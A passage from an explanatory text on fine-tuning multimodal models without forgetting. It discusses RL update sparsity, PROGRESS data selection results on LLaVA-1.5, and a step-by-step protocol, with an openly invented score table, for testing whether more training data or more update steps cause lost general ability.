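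The score is based on a first-order estimate of the effect of changing a single weight by about its own size. Fine-tuning changes millions of weights together, by amounts that aren't known in advance. The experiments suggest that the score's ranking may still be useful, but it can't guarantee how much ability a model will keep.

*RL's Razor* traces the apparent sparsity of reinforcement learning's weight updates to a low-precision number format that rounded small updates to zero. At higher precision the updates were no longer sparse, yet the models performed identically. This is evidence against the earlier suggestion that reinforcement learning forgets less because it updates only a small part of the network.

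### Using less data

If many examples are redundant, a developer can leave them out and take fewer update steps. Chandhok, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What Matters*, tested this on LLaVA-665K, the broad instruction set, with a method called PROGRESS. It groups similar images and questions into clusters, repeatedly measures the model's progress on each, and draws more of the next examples from those where accuracy has the largest relative gain. For example, if accuracy rises from 40% to 50% in one cluster (a 25% gain) and from 80% to 84% in another (a 5% gain), PROGRESS draws more from the first. It still samples from the others, because concentrating on a single cluster would narrow what the model learns.

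On average across 14 benchmarks, LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on a selected 20% of the examples scored 98.8% as high as when it was trained on all of them. With a random 20%, the average was 95.0%, so even random selection caused only a small loss.

PROGRESS's results were uneven across benchmarks. It scored below full training on nine of the 14, including VQAv2 (75.2 against 79.1) and AI2D (52.8 against 56.4), but large gains on VizWiz and CMMMU raised its average. Without those two, PROGRESS reached 96.6% of full training's performance and random selection reached 94.9%, so its lead over random selection falls from 3.8 points to 1.7.

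This was also generalist fine-tuning, so the experiment shows how little of the data the model needed to learn new abilities. It does not measure whether the smaller set would keep a model that already had those abilities from forgetting them.

### A protocol for judging a larger dataset

Before adopting any of these remedies, a developer needs to know whether the extra data caused the loss. The test below uses 40,000 examples of one target task, a batch size of 100 and a learning rate that stays constant after a short warm-up. All the scores are invented.

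Shuffling the examples and taking the first 2,500, the first 10,000 and the full 40,000 gives nested subsets, so a larger one adds examples without replacing any. All questions about the same image should stay together, and the validation and test images should be set aside beforehand.

After training on each subset for 800 steps, comparing the final models holds the number of steps fixed. Comparing the checkpoints saved after two passes through each subset, at steps 50, 200 and 800, holds the number of epochs fixed instead. The constant learning rate makes this second comparison possible without separate runs.

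The table below lists three measurements to take at each checkpoint. The general tests should require several kinds of answer, including letters, short phrases and full captions. Scoring them both strictly and leniently helps show whether a drop is only a change of format.

| Distinct examples | Epochs | Steps | Target | Target, shifted inputs | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0 | 0 | 50 | 45 | 70.0 |
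| 2,500 | 2 | 50 | 62 | 53 | 69.6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 200 | 71 | 57 | 68.9 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 400 | 73 | 55 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | 1 | 400 | 75 | 58 | 68.3 |
| 2,500 | 32 | 800 | 68 | 50 | 66.0 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 800 | 75 | 54 | 66.3 |
| 40,000 | 2 | 800 | 78 | 56 | 66.4 |

The number of updates is a more likely cause of the forgetting than the added examples. When each model trains for two epochs, general ability falls from 69.6 to 66.4 as the dataset grows, but a larger dataset also means more updates. After 800 steps, all three models have lost about the same amount of general ability, and the one trained on the most distinct examples does best on the target task.

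The developer has to write down the stopping rule before the first run. Here, the developer evaluates the model every 200 steps. A checkpoint is eligible if its general ability is within 2 points of the base model's and its accuracy on shifted inputs is within 1 point of the best value so far in that run. The developer chooses the eligible checkpoint with the highest target accuracy. With 10,000 examples, this is step 200, with 71% on the target task. With 40,000, it is step 400, with 75%. The larger dataset is worth using, but for one epoch instead of two.

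Detecting a difference of 1 or 2 points requires a large test set. If exactly one of two models is right on 10% of the questions, the standard error of the difference in their scores is about 1 point with 1,000 questions and 0.5 points with 4,000. The rule for choosing a checkpoint should use validation questions, and the final scores should come from test questions not used in that choice.

Results also vary between training runs. In the ImageNet-R experiment by Lou and colleagues, forgetting under GRPO was 20.0 points, with a spread of 4.9 across three orders of the same categories. The developer should repeat the whole procedure with at least three seeds, reshuffling the examples each time so that the smaller subsets also change. Three seeds require nine runs and 7,200 steps, nine times the compute of training once on the full dataset. If the gain from 71% to 75% appears with only one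 of the three seeds, it does not yet justify using the larger dataset.
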